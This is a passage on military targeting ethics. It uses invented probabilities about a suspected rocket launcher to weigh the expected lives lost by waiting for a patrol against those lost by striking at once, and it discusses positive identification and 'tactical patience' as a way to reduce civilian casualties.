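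Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a truck is a launcher and a 20 per cent chance that it is a farmer's. A patrol could find out in 20 minutes, but if the truck is a launcher, there is a 30 per cent chance that it fires in that time and kills two soldiers on average. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 × 2, or 0.48 soldiers' lives. If the truck is a farmer's, an immediate strike kills two civilians, so the expected loss from striking is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 civilian lives. A patrol that recognises nine farmers' trucks in ten would save 0.36 of those lives. On these invented figures, waiting for the patrol would lose more lives than it saves. If the chance of the launcher firing were only 10 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.16 soldiers' lives, and the check would clearly be worthwhile.

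Legally, a commander cannot decide just by subtracting one figure from the other. An 80 per cent chance may fall short of the reasonable certainty that positive identification requires, in which case the commander has to wait or protect the troops in some other way, perhaps by moving them. But the calculation does show that an officer who claims urgency should have to state what the target is likely to do in the next 20 minutes and what evidence supports that prediction.

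The ICRC describes "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, citing US Army guidance from 2016. That guidance is based on field experience, not a controlled trial. Patience is easiest where the enemy has few rockets. It is also easy when the target is a building, such as a barracks, because it cannot move. Taking a day to find out who currently uses it will not get soldiers killed unless someone inside is about to attack.
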